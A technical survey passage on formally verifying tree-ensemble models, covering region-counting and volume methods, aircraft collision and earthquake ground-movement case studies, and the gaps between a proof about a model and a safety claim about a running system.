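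Anyone who reimplements BoxQTE should also correct a formula that speeds up the search by skipping inputs already known to violate the rule. As printed, it requires an input to lie both below and above the neighbourhood of a box, which is impossible; the "and" should be "or". A program that followed the printed formula would stop after the first partner for each box and could report too small a share of violating inputs.

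Knowing the violating regions also makes it easy to generate examples of violations. On the German Credit dataset, changing age alters the decision for only 0.04% of possible inputs. The best of four fairness-testing tools found 1,930 such cases in an hour, whereas BoxQTE located the regions and drew almost a million examples from them in 32 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues say the main limitation is the steep growth in the number of pairs, and they tested no ensemble with more than 50 trees.

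### Counting regions with decision diagrams

XCount, the tool of Naik and colleagues, counts regions instead of measuring volume. It describes each region by a string of answers to all the threshold tests in the model. In the braking model, the input r = 3, s = 55 answers the tests r ≤ 2, r ≤ 5, s ≤ 40 and s ≤ 60 with the string no, yes, no, yes. Each string that can occur corresponds to one of the nine cells of the threshold grid, which have these scores:

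| Speed | r ≤ 2 | 2 < r ≤ 5 | r > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 40 | +1 | −4 | −4 |
| 40 < s ≤ 60 | +5 | 0 | −3 |
| s > 60 | +5 | +3 | 0 |

XCount counts the regions from which a limited change in chosen inputs can move the score by more than a set gap. Suppose only the distance r may change, it may cross one threshold, and the gap is 2. Crossing r = 2 changes the score by 5, 5 and 2 in the three rows, so the regions on both sides of that threshold qualify in the first two rows, which gives four. Crossing r = 5 changes the score by 0, 3 and 3, so four regions also qualify there. The middle region is in both groups, so the total is seven.

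The program stores the trees as algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests the thresholds in a fixed order and ends in a number, like a tree, but it merges identical branches. Adding the diagrams of all the trees gives the ensemble's output. A single diagram for a large ensemble does not fit in memory, so XCount handles each crossing separately, as in the example. It removes unreachable branches, builds a diagram of the change in score, and counts the strings for which the change exceeds the gap.

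To avoid counting a region twice, XCount keeps a random sample of regions:

1. Before adding regions from a new crossing, it deletes from the sample any that the new crossing also contains.
2. It then draws new regions so that each enters the sample at the same average rate p.
3. If the sample becomes too large, it halves p and drops each stored region with probability one half.
4. At the end, it divides the size of the sample by p.

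Naik and colleagues prove that the estimate falls within a chosen relative error of the true count with at least a chosen probability. Their experiments used an error of 10% and a probability of 90%. At these settings, their formula limits the sample to about 6,600 regions, however many the model has. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it.

The experiments covered 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. The limits were 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The two general-purpose competitors were model counters, programs that count the solutions of a logical formula.

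| Method | Type of count | Problems solved | Average time, unsolved counted as 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCount | Estimate | 1,552 | 1,937 s |
| Ganak | Exact | 721 | 2,901 s |
| ApproxMC | Estimate | 579 | 3,005 s |
| One diagram for the whole model | Exact | 153 | 3,428 s |

XCount solved more than twice as many problems as Ganak. The unsolved problems dominate the average times. Without them, the averages are about 180 seconds per problem for XCount, 505 for Ganak and 320 for ApproxMC, although each tool solved a different set. XCount still solved fewer than half of the problems overall, and fewer than half of those on models with more than 400 threshold tests, which a hundred trees of depth 3 can easily exceed.

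As with SensPB, rounding the leaf values adds an error. With 100 trees and leaf values rounded to three decimals, the change in score can be off by up to 0.1. That is small compared with the gap of 2 used for eight of the datasets, but larger than the gap of 0.05 used for the two particle physics datasets.

Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator who accepts a credit model only if it is sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. With a relative error of up to 10%, an estimate of 0.95% would not be low enough, because the true figure could be almost 1.06%. The estimate would have to be 0.9% or lower, and even then there is up to a 10% chance that the tool's random choices produce a larger error. BoxQTE's limits don't have this chance of error.

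The regulator would also have to decide what the 1% is a percentage of. In the braking example, seven of the nine regions are 78% by count but only 72% by volume. Region counts also depend on where a model's thresholds fall. To compare models trained with different complexity penalties, Naik and colleagues had to divide the input space using the thresholds of all the models together. On that common grid, stronger penalties led to fewer sensitive regions.

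### From a share to a failure rate

The braking fault in the opening example takes up 10% of the volume that the rule covers. It also takes up one of the three equivalence classes that the rule touches (33%) and one of four grid cells (25%). None of these figures is the probability that the car will fail to brake when it should.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* notes that one can interpret the violating share as the probability of breaking the requirement. This holds only if every input in the region is equally likely, and real inputs seldom are. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, make the assumption explicit by including a probability distribution over inputs in the requirement. They default to a uniform distribution when nothing better is available, and the resulting probability equals the violating share of the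 volume.

With a different distribution, the program adds up the probability of each failing box instead of its volume. Suppose records show that 70% of the readings covered by the braking rule have speeds of at most 60, spread evenly over distances from 0 to 4. Half of these have r > 2, so the failing box receives 35% of the readings, not 10%. If only 2% of the readings had such speeds, the figure would be 1% for the same model and fault. The failure rate over all driving is this figure multiplied by how often the rule applies. If the rule covers one reading in 10,000, then 35% becomes 3.5 failures per 100,000 readings.

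Readings are also not independent. A car that approaches an obstacle at a steady speed of 55 passes through every distance between 4 and 2, so it meets the fault on every such approach. For a safety engineer, the failure rate per approach may matter more than the rate per reading. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) calls for an explicit operational profile (a description of how people will use the software) and adopts a measure similar to the probability of failure per demand.

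The input distribution can be modelled with a density estimation tree, one of the options that Morettin and colleagues describe. The tree divides the inputs into boxes and stores the probability of each box in a leaf. These boxes can be intersected with the failing boxes of an ensemble. The volume of each intersection is the product of its side lengths, whereas the volume of a general shape is hard to compute. The number of boxes can still make the calculation difficult.

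The larger problem is usually estimating how likely inputs are to fall in each box. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a system's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, estimates the failure probability in each from field data, and weights it by how often the situation occurs, which also has to be estimated. For a tree ensemble and a requirement that sets a fixed limit on the output, verification already shows whether each box passes or fails, so only the likelihood of each box has to be estimated from data.

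Those data are scarce for rare situations. In Herd and colleagues' method, an estimate with two possible outcomes has an uncertainty of 2/(k + 2) after k observations, which is 1 with no data and 0.02 after 98 observations. A failing box that no recorded trip has entered should therefore keep a high uncertainty, not a weight of zero. The weights also go out of date if the car moves to another city or its drivers change their habits. A requirement that holds in every box needs no weights, because its failure rate is zero under any distribution over the verified inputs.

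## Applied studies with domain requirements

Most published experiments on tree ensembles check robustness around test points, a requirement that can be written without knowing the task. A few studies instead take their requirements from an engineering field. The two most detailed concern aircraft collisions and earthquakes, and in both, accurate models violated some of the requirements.

### Aircraft collision advisories

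ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions and motion of the aircraft and an intruder to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. An early design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. That network takes the other five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores each advisory, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

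*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten rules for these networks, which later researchers adopted as a benchmark. Rule 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing faulty networks, lists the exact limits. The rule applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, the two headings differ by at least 3.10 radians (nearly opposite), and the aircraft and intruder are flying at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second, respectively. These limits form a box, so VoTE can check the rule directly.

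At a combined speed of 1,940 feet per second, the two aircraft meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time, so no advisory given at that point can do much. The rule therefore tests whether the model's advice is consistent, and a safety engineer would also need a rule for the same encounter half a minute earlier.

In their 2021 study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained boosted models with 200 trees of depth 10 to imitate the networks. They sampled 2 million inputs per region of the input space, used the networks' answers as labels, and redrew every sample that broke a rule. The models reached accuracies above 95%, measured as agreement with the networks and not as correct advice in flight. VoTE's checks took between about 1 second and 634 seconds. That is quick for models with up to 10^602 path combinations, probably because there are only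 five inputs and many of the rules cover a small box of the input space.

| Rule | Requirement | Networks covered | Neural networks | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 held, 4 timed out | Held |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 held, 35 broke it | Some broke it |
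| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | Held |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | Held |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | Held |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | Broke it |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Broke it |
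| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broke it | Held |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | Broke it |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in another situation: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | Held |

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's printed count for rule 2 can't be right. They list 36 passes and 4 failures, 40 models in total, but Katz and colleagues applied the rule to only 36 networks. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), a later paper on the same networks, excludes two of those, which leaves 34. A count of 32 passes and 4 failures would fit the original 36, but that correction is a guess.

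Rule 2 may also be a bad rule. After 35 networks broke it, Katz and colleagues called the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. If the rule is bad, the redrawing removed legitimate examples from the trees' training data, and the trees' failures may not be faults either.

The trees did not always satisfy the same rules as the networks they imitated. The network covered by rule 8 violated it, but the tree model imitating that network satisfied it. For rules 6 and 9, the networks satisfied the rules and the tree models violated them. A property proved for a network therefore may not hold for a tree model that agrees with it 95% of the time. Verification was much faster for the trees, though. Proving rule 6 for one network took 180,288 seconds, about 50 hours, while the slowest check on the trees took less than 11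 minutes. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed and verifiers for neural networks have improved a great deal since 2017.

Models trained only on compliant examples still broke the rules because a tree learner picks each threshold from the examples on either side of it, not from the rule itself. Suppose a car must brake at any distance up to 2 metres, and the nearest examples are at 1.6 metres (brake) and 2.2 metres (don't brake). Many learners would put the threshold halfway, at 1.9 metres, and the car would not brake at 1.95 metres, although both examples obey the rule. Two million points in five dimensions amount to only about 18 different values per input, so such gaps are common.

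Learners also minimise the average error, and an accuracy of 95% still allows one wrong answer in 20. Redrawing the samples may even have done harm. Wherever a network broke a rule, the sample was replaced with one from elsewhere, so the trees had no example at that point and had to generalise from nearby ones. Relabelling the sample with the best advisory that the rule allows would have given them an example that obeys the rule.

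### Ground movement in earthquakes

Lateral spreading is the permanent sideways movement of the ground towards a river bank or other open face after an earthquake has liquefied the soil. It breaks pipes and damages bridge foundations. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, by Krishna Kumar of the University of Texas at Austin, uses records of 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The ground had moved more than 0.3 metres at 42% of the sites. The models predict whether a site exceeds this threshold from four inputs: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest open face, the slope, and the peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking as a multiple of gravity (g).

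The study began from a known fault. In earlier work, a boosted model with about 84% accuracy had predicted less spreading under stronger shaking for some inputs. Kumar wrote four rules:

- A. If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model must not predict spreading. Field studies found hardly any surface effects below 3 to 4 metres, so the limit is cautious.
- B. Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk, all else being equal.
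- C. If the open face is more than 2.5 kilometres away and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading. No documented spread in Christchurch reached that far, and the weakest shaking with confirmed spreading was 0.37 g.
- D. The same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1%. A model that meets C therefore meets D as well.

An SMT solver checked several kinds of model. The boosted ensembles were XGBoost models with 100 trees of depth 5. The additive models were explainable boosting machines, which sum one step function per input and some for pairs of inputs. Some versions had monotone constraints, which force the prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises.

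| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| XGBoost, monotone in three inputs | 69.3% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| Additive, unconstrained | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Additive, monotone in shaking only | 70.5% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| Additive, monotone in all four inputs | 67.2% | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved |

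For the unconstrained XGBoost model, the solver found each violation within a second. One counterexample to rule A is a site with groundwater at 5.001 metres, where the model gives a 52% probability of spreading. The solver returns any input that breaks the rule, not the worst one, so a narrow violation like this doesn't rule out larger ones. For another site, with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model gives 91%.

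The same caution applies to the best additive model, which Kumar says narrowly breaks rule A. Kumar's evidence is one site with a probability of 50.3%, a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. If the model rises with slope and shaking, as its constraints intend, the same site with a slope of 10.5% and shaking of 0.57 g scores at least as high. The worst violation would then be at the corner of the input domain with the steepest slope, the strongest shaking, no distance to the open face and groundwater just below 5 metres. Running the model once at that corner would give the exact size of that violation.

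Monotone constraints control the direction of an input's effect but not the level of the output, so they ensured rule B but not rule A. The constrained XGBoost model still predicted spreading at a site 11 metres from an open face with groundwater at 5.014 metres. Proving rule B for this model took 0.6 seconds tree by tree, and 480 seconds when the solver compared two copies of the whole ensemble.

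### What the lost accuracy measures

Kumar also trained 33 variants, and none combined more than 80% accuracy with full compliance. Kumar compared all 33 only on rule B, using 120 sampled series of increasing shaking. Unconstrained models were 74% to 84% accurate and nearly always failed the test, while constrained models were 67% to 71% accurate and always passed. Always predicting "no spreading" would be right at about 58% of the sites, so the constraints removed about half of the XGBoost model's advantage over a constant answer.

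Some of the rules can be enforced with less loss of accuracy. Only four training sites fall under rule C, and none of them spread. A few lines of code could cap the model's output in the regions of rules A and C, which would enforce A, C and D whatever the trees compute. The cap would change no correct prediction at those four sites. It would also preserve rule B, because it lowers predictions only where shaking is weak or, at every level of shaking, where the groundwater is deep. Adding it to the monotone XGBoost model would satisfy all four rules. Kumar mentions capping as a possible extension. However, the cap hides the fault without correcting it, so a site with groundwater at 4.99 metres could still get a confident prediction of spreading.

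The significant loss of accuracy comes from rule B, and it depends on the data as much as on the rule. All the records come from one earthquake. Suppose the shaking was strongest in a district with firm soil. Soil type is not one of the four inputs, so stronger shaking would go with less spreading in the records, and a model that obeys rule B would have to get those sites wrong. The test sites come from the same earthquake, so a model that breaks the rule would score better on them. On a different earthquake, the constrained model might lose less accuracy, or even be more accurate than the unconstrained one.

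### Testing and explanations on the same fault

To compare verification with testing, Kumar ran the unconstrained XGBoost model on an evenly spaced grid with 200 values per input variable, or 1.6 billion points. The grid test took 184 seconds and found no violation of rule C, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lie between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from an open face, on ground with a slope below 0.05%.

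The grid missed the fault because its roughly 32.6 million points in the region of rule C had only 48 different distances, none of them inside the sliver. If the sliver extends over all groundwater depths and all shaking below 0.35 g, it takes up about 0.003% of the region, and the same number of random points would include about 1,000 inside it. Random testing could therefore have found the fault, but it could not have proved rule C for the model that meets it.

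The second comparison is with SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction into contributions from the individual inputs. For the site with groundwater at 5.65 metres and a 91% prediction, the contributions on the model's internal scale were +1.67 for distance, +0.61 for shaking, +0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater. Groundwater is the input that makes the prediction a violation, but its contribution was the smallest in size. An engineer who looked at the largest numbers would see strong shaking and a steep slope, and find the prediction reasonable.

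The SHAP contribution of −0.12 is accurate, and an engineer who knows that deep groundwater should rule out spreading could see that it is far too small. But SHAP explains one prediction at a time, so finding such an error requires someone to look at the right site with the rule in mind. A SHAP plot first exposed the model's error with shaking.

### Requirements that do not fit a box

The aircraft and earthquake rules mostly set limits on single inputs, so the regions they cover are boxes. Other requirements cover regions with different shapes. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani studied rotated images under changing light, with road signs in mind. A banked road makes a sign look tilted, and reflections brighten or darken parts of it. All the rotated versions of one image form a curve in 784-dimensional space. Their pixel intervals, which allow for 2 levels of darkening and 3 of brightening, enclose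 this curve in a box.

An angle between two of the 1,001 sampled angles could push a pixel slightly outside its interval. No angle between 0 and 10 degrees is more than 0.005 degrees from a sampled one. A rotation of 0.005 degrees moves even a corner pixel by less than 0.002 pixel widths, which changes its brightness by less than one level out of 255. Widening every interval by one more level would therefore extend a proof to all angles between 0 and 10 degrees.

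Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani doubled the training data with randomly rotated digits, but their models still often failed to classify digits both correctly and stably. Going from 5 to 20 boosted trees of depth 5 raised accuracy from 79.6% to 91.6%, but the share of digits classified both correctly and stably fell from 40.9% to 20.2%, which they attribute to overfitting. They also warn that someone who knows the task must choose the range of angles, because a strongly rotated digit may no longer look like the original.

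*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues) adds trees to the model to avoid the false alarms that an enclosing box can cause with whole-number inputs. Suppose x and y can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a question concerns only inputs with x + y = 3. Of the 16 combinations, 12 are forbidden. For each forbidden combination, the method adds a tree to the class the search is looking for. The tree gives a large negative value on that combination and 0 elsewhere. This penalty equals the largest possible gap between two class scores, so the class cannot win on a forbidden input. Veritas, which accepts only boxes, can then search the enlarged model. Each additional input in the condition multiplies the number of extra trees, so the method suits conditions on two or three inputs with few values.

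Jain and colleagues needed such conditions because their models choose actions one after another, and they had to check whether any sequence of actions leads from an allowed start to an unsafe state. One of their benchmarks is a simplified version of an Airbus logistics problem, in which transport planes and a factory exchange aircraft parts through a limited number of storage racks. Another tests whether a small robot will ever drive into a wall a given number of steps ahead. Veritas was faster than the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems. The tree models imitated neural networks, as in the aircraft study, and typically took orders of magnitude less time to verify than the networks while choosing actions about as well.

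### Repairing a model after a failed check

Kumar describes the earthquake study as a verify-fix-verify loop. An engineer trains a model for accuracy, verifies every rule, studies the counterexamples, changes the model, and then verifies it again because retraining can introduce new faults. In this study a person chose each fix, and the loop ended with three of the four rules proved.

*VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) automates the loop of verification and retraining for controllers that consist of a single decision tree. Its verifier splits the set of all possible starting states along the tree's leaves, simulates each piece one step forward, and repeats this for up to 200 steps. The computed pieces slightly overestimate the states the system can reach, so a "safe" result is a proof, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. If a piece reaches a forbidden state, the program traces it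 back to an earlier state from which the controller might still have avoided the failure. Half of the new training runs then start from such earlier states.

On MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position. The runs are not all independent, because they include pruned and unpruned copies of the same trees. On CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still less than half of the 200 required. The counterexamples helped, since retraining without them took ten rounds to match what VESPA achieved in two. One of the original CartPole controllers had a nearly perfect average score in simulation, but the verifier could prove only its first 27 steps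 safe.

| Study | Who wrote the rules | Inputs | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani | The researchers who first verified the networks, some of whom had helped to develop them | 5 | Published the verdicts |
| Ground movement, Kumar | The researcher, from field evidence | 4 | Added constraints, retrained and verified again |
| Image changes, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani | The researchers, who chose the angles and lighting | 784 | Proposed using counterexamples in training |
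| Control exercises, König and colleagues | The designers of the simulations and the researchers | 2 or 4 | Retrained from counterexamples and verified again |

None of these rules came from an operator or regulator responsible for a system in service. The aircraft rules come closest because people who knew the design helped write them, but even they had to reconsider rule 2 when nearly every network broke it. Researchers who write the rules and train the models can also adjust either until the models satisfy the rules. Kumar guarded against one form of this by rechecking rule A with limits from 3 to 6 metres. The unconstrained model broke the rule at every limit, so the failure did not depend on the choice of 5 metres.

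## From a proof about the model to a claim about the system

A safety argument has to show that a running system avoids a hazard, such as a car hitting an obstacle. A proof about a tree ensemble shows only that the trained model meets a written requirement. The developer still has to show that the requirement addresses the hazard, that the code in the car computes the same function as the verified model, that the verifier's result is correct, and that the car behaves safely when it acts on the model's outputs.

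### From the hazard to the requirement

A rule might require a car to brake whenever an obstacle is at most 20 metres away. If the car slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs v²/16 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, which is about 14 metres at v = 15 and 25 metres at v = 20. At the higher speed, a car that follows the rule still hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. A verifier that checks the model against the rule cannot find this fault, because the fault is in the rule. Evidence that the rule is adequate has to come from braking measurements and from reviewers who know the vehicle.

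Most published requirements are only partial. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the ten aircraft collision rules "mere sanity checks" that do not make a complete safety argument. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar describes the four earthquake rules as necessary conditions, so a model can satisfy all of them and still predict badly. Kumar took the thresholds from the Christchurch data and advises engineers elsewhere to set their own. A proof that uses the 2.5-kilometre limit is therefore useful only where that limit is right, although the proof is mathematically valid anywhere.

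Local robustness leaves even more unproven. In the vehicle collision study, the verifier checked 3,000 test points, varying each of six inputs by up to 0.05. The box around each point is 0.1 wide in every direction, so it covers at most a millionth of the input space, and all 3,000 boxes cover at most 0.3%. Even if a forest passes at every point, nothing follows about the rest of the space.

In perception tasks, engineers use robustness because they have no better property to verify. Nobody can write down, in terms of 784 pixel values, which images show a 7. The only specification is a set of labelled examples, and robustness extends each label to inputs close to its example.

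A complete specification does exist when a model replaces an older program. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks that replace the large lookup tables in aircraft collision avoidance systems. In an earlier version of the idea, researchers divided a reduced part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used a verifier to check whether the network could only give advisories that agreed with the table in each box. They stored the table entries for every box that failed or stayed undecided. At run time, a program searches the stored boxes first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combined system then agrees with the table throughout that region.

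Christensen and colleagues instead compared the network with the table at every grid point, which leaves the inputs between grid points without a guarantee. Tree ensembles would suit the older method, since a verifier can determine exactly which outputs are possible in a box of inputs, though the table must still be correct.

### From the model file to the running code

Suppose a tree sends an input x left if it is at most 0.1 and right otherwise, and a safety rule for all inputs above 0.1 holds only on the right branch. In exact arithmetic, x = 0.100000001 goes right. But the two 32-bit floating-point numbers nearest to 0.1 are roughly 0.099999994 and 0.1000000015, and the threshold and the input both round to the second one. The program then finds them equal and sends the input left. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would have proved a rule that the running model breaks.

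A program that rounds the input to 32 bits but keeps a 64-bit threshold gives yet another result. The rounded input is above the threshold, which is almost exactly 0.1, so it goes right. An input of exactly 0.1 also goes right, although it should go left. Libraries that test x < c have the opposite problem. An input of 0.0999999999 should go left, but it rounds to the same number as the threshold and goes right.

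The remedy is to give the verifier the thresholds exactly as the code stores them and to check the rule on the rounded inputs. Rounding preserves order and 20 is a 32-bit number, so a distance of at most 20 metres is still at most 20 after rounding. But 0.1 is not a 32-bit number, and an input of 0.1 rounds to a value just above that limit. In such cases the engineer should widen the verified region by one rounding step. Kumar's solver uses exact real numbers, so its proofs need this extra step before they apply to compiled code.

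Addition causes a similar difficulty. Suppose ten trees all give a probability of 1. A program that adds these values and then divides by ten gets exactly 1, but one that divides each value by ten first gets 1.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, which breaks the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1. VoTE copies scikit-learn's order of summation to avoid such differences.

An engineer who doesn't know the order in which a program adds the tree values can use an error bound that holds for every order. When a program adds B numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about (B − 1) × 6 × 10^−8 times the sum of their absolute values. For 100 trees with values between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.0006, so a proof that the exact score is at least 0.001 guarantees that the computed score is positive. The bound doesn't cover an input that takes the wrong branch, which can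 change a tree's value by any amount.

Boosted models usually also contain a base score, a constant that the library adds to the sum of the trees. Some files store it on a different scale from the leaf values. Suppose a classifier's base score is the average rate of ground movement at the Christchurch sites, 42%, and the file stores it as the probability 0.42. The leaf values are log-odds, and 42% in log-odds is ln(0.42/0.58) = −0.32. A converter that dropped the base score would raise every sum by 0.32, and one that added 0.42 without converting it would raise every sum by 0.74. Either error can lead a verifier to prove a property that the original model violates, or to report a violation that the original model doesn't have.

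Sign conventions are another source of mistakes. In the aircraft study, the networks gave the best advisory the lowest score, but CatBoost picks the one with the highest. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore reversed the sign of every leaf value after training. Without this change, the verifier would have treated the worst advisory as the best.

To guard against errors of this kind when they moved Silva's models into VoTE, they used a round-trip check. If F is the original model and conv the converter, they wrote a second program that converts back and tested whether

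F = conv⁻¹(conv(F)).

The round trip showed no discrepancies. A round trip reveals any loss of information. If the converter cut thresholds to three decimals, for example, the second program could not restore the missing digits. But the check can't reveal an error that both programs share. If the same person wrote both and thought that Silva's files meant x < c when they meant x ≤ c, the programs would make the same mistake in opposite directions, and the file would come back unchanged.

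Comparing three versions of the model directly closes most of this gap. For every test in every tree, the engineer picks an input that reaches the test and sets the tested variable to the threshold, then to the next 32-bit numbers below and above it. The original library, the verifier's copy of the model and the compiled code on the car's processor should all give the same tree outputs. The 25 full trees of depth 10 have 25,575 tests, so this takes fewer than 77,000 runs of each version, which a computer finishes in seconds.

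### Trusting the verifier

A verifier is a program and can contain bugs. The comparison project behind *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models* exposed bugs in both Silva and VoTE. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2021 paper, however, the two tools agreed wherever they had solved the same number of images.

The two accounts are compatible. The bugs may have been fixed before the 2021 runs, or they may affect only other models. In the 2021 experiments, both tools finished in time on only six of the ten models, so the four hardest provide no evidence about whether the tools agree. Equal totals are also weaker evidence than equal verdicts, since two tools could disagree about individual images and still arrive at the same count. The 2021 paper identifies the exact version of each tool, and a safety argument should do the same, because a bug report for one version is weak evidence about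 another.

A bug that produces a false proof may go unnoticed, whereas a developer can expose a false counterexample by running the model on it. Running a second tool helps against such errors only to the extent that the two tools are independent. Different teams developed Silva and VoTE, but both tools use abstract interpretation, and the 2021 comparison ran them on the same model files, so an error in those files would have affected both.

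In aviation, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires a developer to qualify any tool that replaces or automates a required step if nobody checks its output. Its companion, DO-330, defines five levels of rigour for this qualification. The stricter levels apply to a generator that turns trees into C code, because it can introduce an error into the aircraft's software. A verifier can only miss an existing error, so it usually falls under the lowest level, or one level higher if the developer relies on its proofs to drop other checks on the most critical software.

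In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies the same principle to tools that themselves use AI. A tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output. Otherwise, the degree of qualification should match the risk.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani claimed in 2018 that VoRF's method is simple enough for developers to certify a tool based on it for use in a running system. The algorithm fits on half a page, which makes qualification far more plausible than for a commercial optimisation package. But the bugs in VoTE show that a short algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly, and qualification would also have to cover the file converters and every property checker that a user writes.

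Another way is to check each proof and leave the verifier unqualified. During abstraction-refinement, a verifier could record every split it makes and the bounds on every piece that passes. A second, much smaller program would confirm that the recorded pieces cover the whole region and recompute the bounds on each. This checker needs no search strategy, so less can go wrong in it. For the braking rule with r ≤ 2, the record would contain a single piece with bounds of 1 and 5, but for a hard model it could contain billions of pieces.

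### From one output to a whole journey

A rule about one output does not describe what happens when a car or an aircraft acts on many outputs in a row. Suppose a controller meets the rule by braking exactly when the obstacle is at most 20 metres away, but decides only once per second. The car starts 30 to 35 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 14 to 16 metres per second.

1. At the start, every possible distance is above 20 metres, so the car keeps its speed.
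2. One second later, it is between 14 and 21 metres away. The program splits this range at the threshold. Cars at up to 20 metres brake, and those between 20 and 21 metres do not.
3. After another second, the cars that did not brake are between 4 and 7 metres away. They brake now, but need at least 12 metres to stop.

Some of the cars crash even though the controller never breaks the rule. If the controller made a decision every tenth of a second, a car at 16 metres per second would travel at most 1.6 metres before braking and would stop in time.

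A violation in the model can also have little effect on the system. If a model failed to brake between 19.9 and 20 metres, a verifier would rightly report a violation. But a car at 16 metres per second crosses that strip in less than a hundredth of a second, so if the model makes decisions frequently, the fault would hardly change where the car stops.

Closed-loop verification follows all possible states from one decision to the next, as in the three steps above. VESPA does this for single-tree controllers, and Jain and colleagues check sequences of actions by tree ensembles, but both used simulated exercises. The method needs a second model, of how the car or aircraft responds, and the proof depends on that model's accuracy. If the real car slowed by 6 metres per second every second instead of the 8 in the model, stopping from 16 metres per second would take 21 metres instead of 16. The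 proof also covers only a limited number of steps, unless the program can show that the car never leaves a set of safe states.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rule about a single output leaves out much of an aircraft encounter. TCAS, the system in service today, assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to respond to an advisory. It may then strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory as the other aircraft moves. Two advisories can each be reasonable when issued and still be dangerous in sequence, for example if the second reverses the first just as the pilot has begun to climb. Designers therefore also estimate collision risk over whole encounters. Simulation studies suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carries it. A proof about single advisories cannot replace such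 an estimate, but it can rule out some faults that would increase that risk.

### Inputs outside the verified domain

A tree gives an answer for any input, even one unlike its training data. The Christchurch records contain shaking between 0.33 and 0.57 g. For a site with 0.7 g, the trees follow the same branches as for an otherwise identical site at 0.57 g, because training placed no threshold above the largest recorded value. A proof that the output stays within fixed limits therefore also holds beyond the data without extra work. The proof does not show that predictions there are accurate, and the output contains no warning that the input is outside the recorded range.

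Faulty readings can be worse. Many programs represent a missing value as NaN ("not a number"), and in standard computer arithmetic the test NaN ≤ c is false for every number c. If the distance sensor of the car in the opening example fails and delivers NaN, the first tree takes the "no" branch when it tests whether the distance is at most 20 metres. At 10 metres per second the score is 0.4, and the car does not brake, whatever is in front of it. The proof does not cover this case because NaN lies in no interval. Some libraries instead send missing values down a branch chosen in training, and a verifier would have to follow that branch too.

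The usual protection is a monitor that compares every input with its verified range before the model runs. If any input is missing or out of range, the monitor switches to a fallback, such as braking gently and alerting the driver. With six inputs, the monitor makes twelve comparisons and is simple enough for engineers to verify by traditional means.

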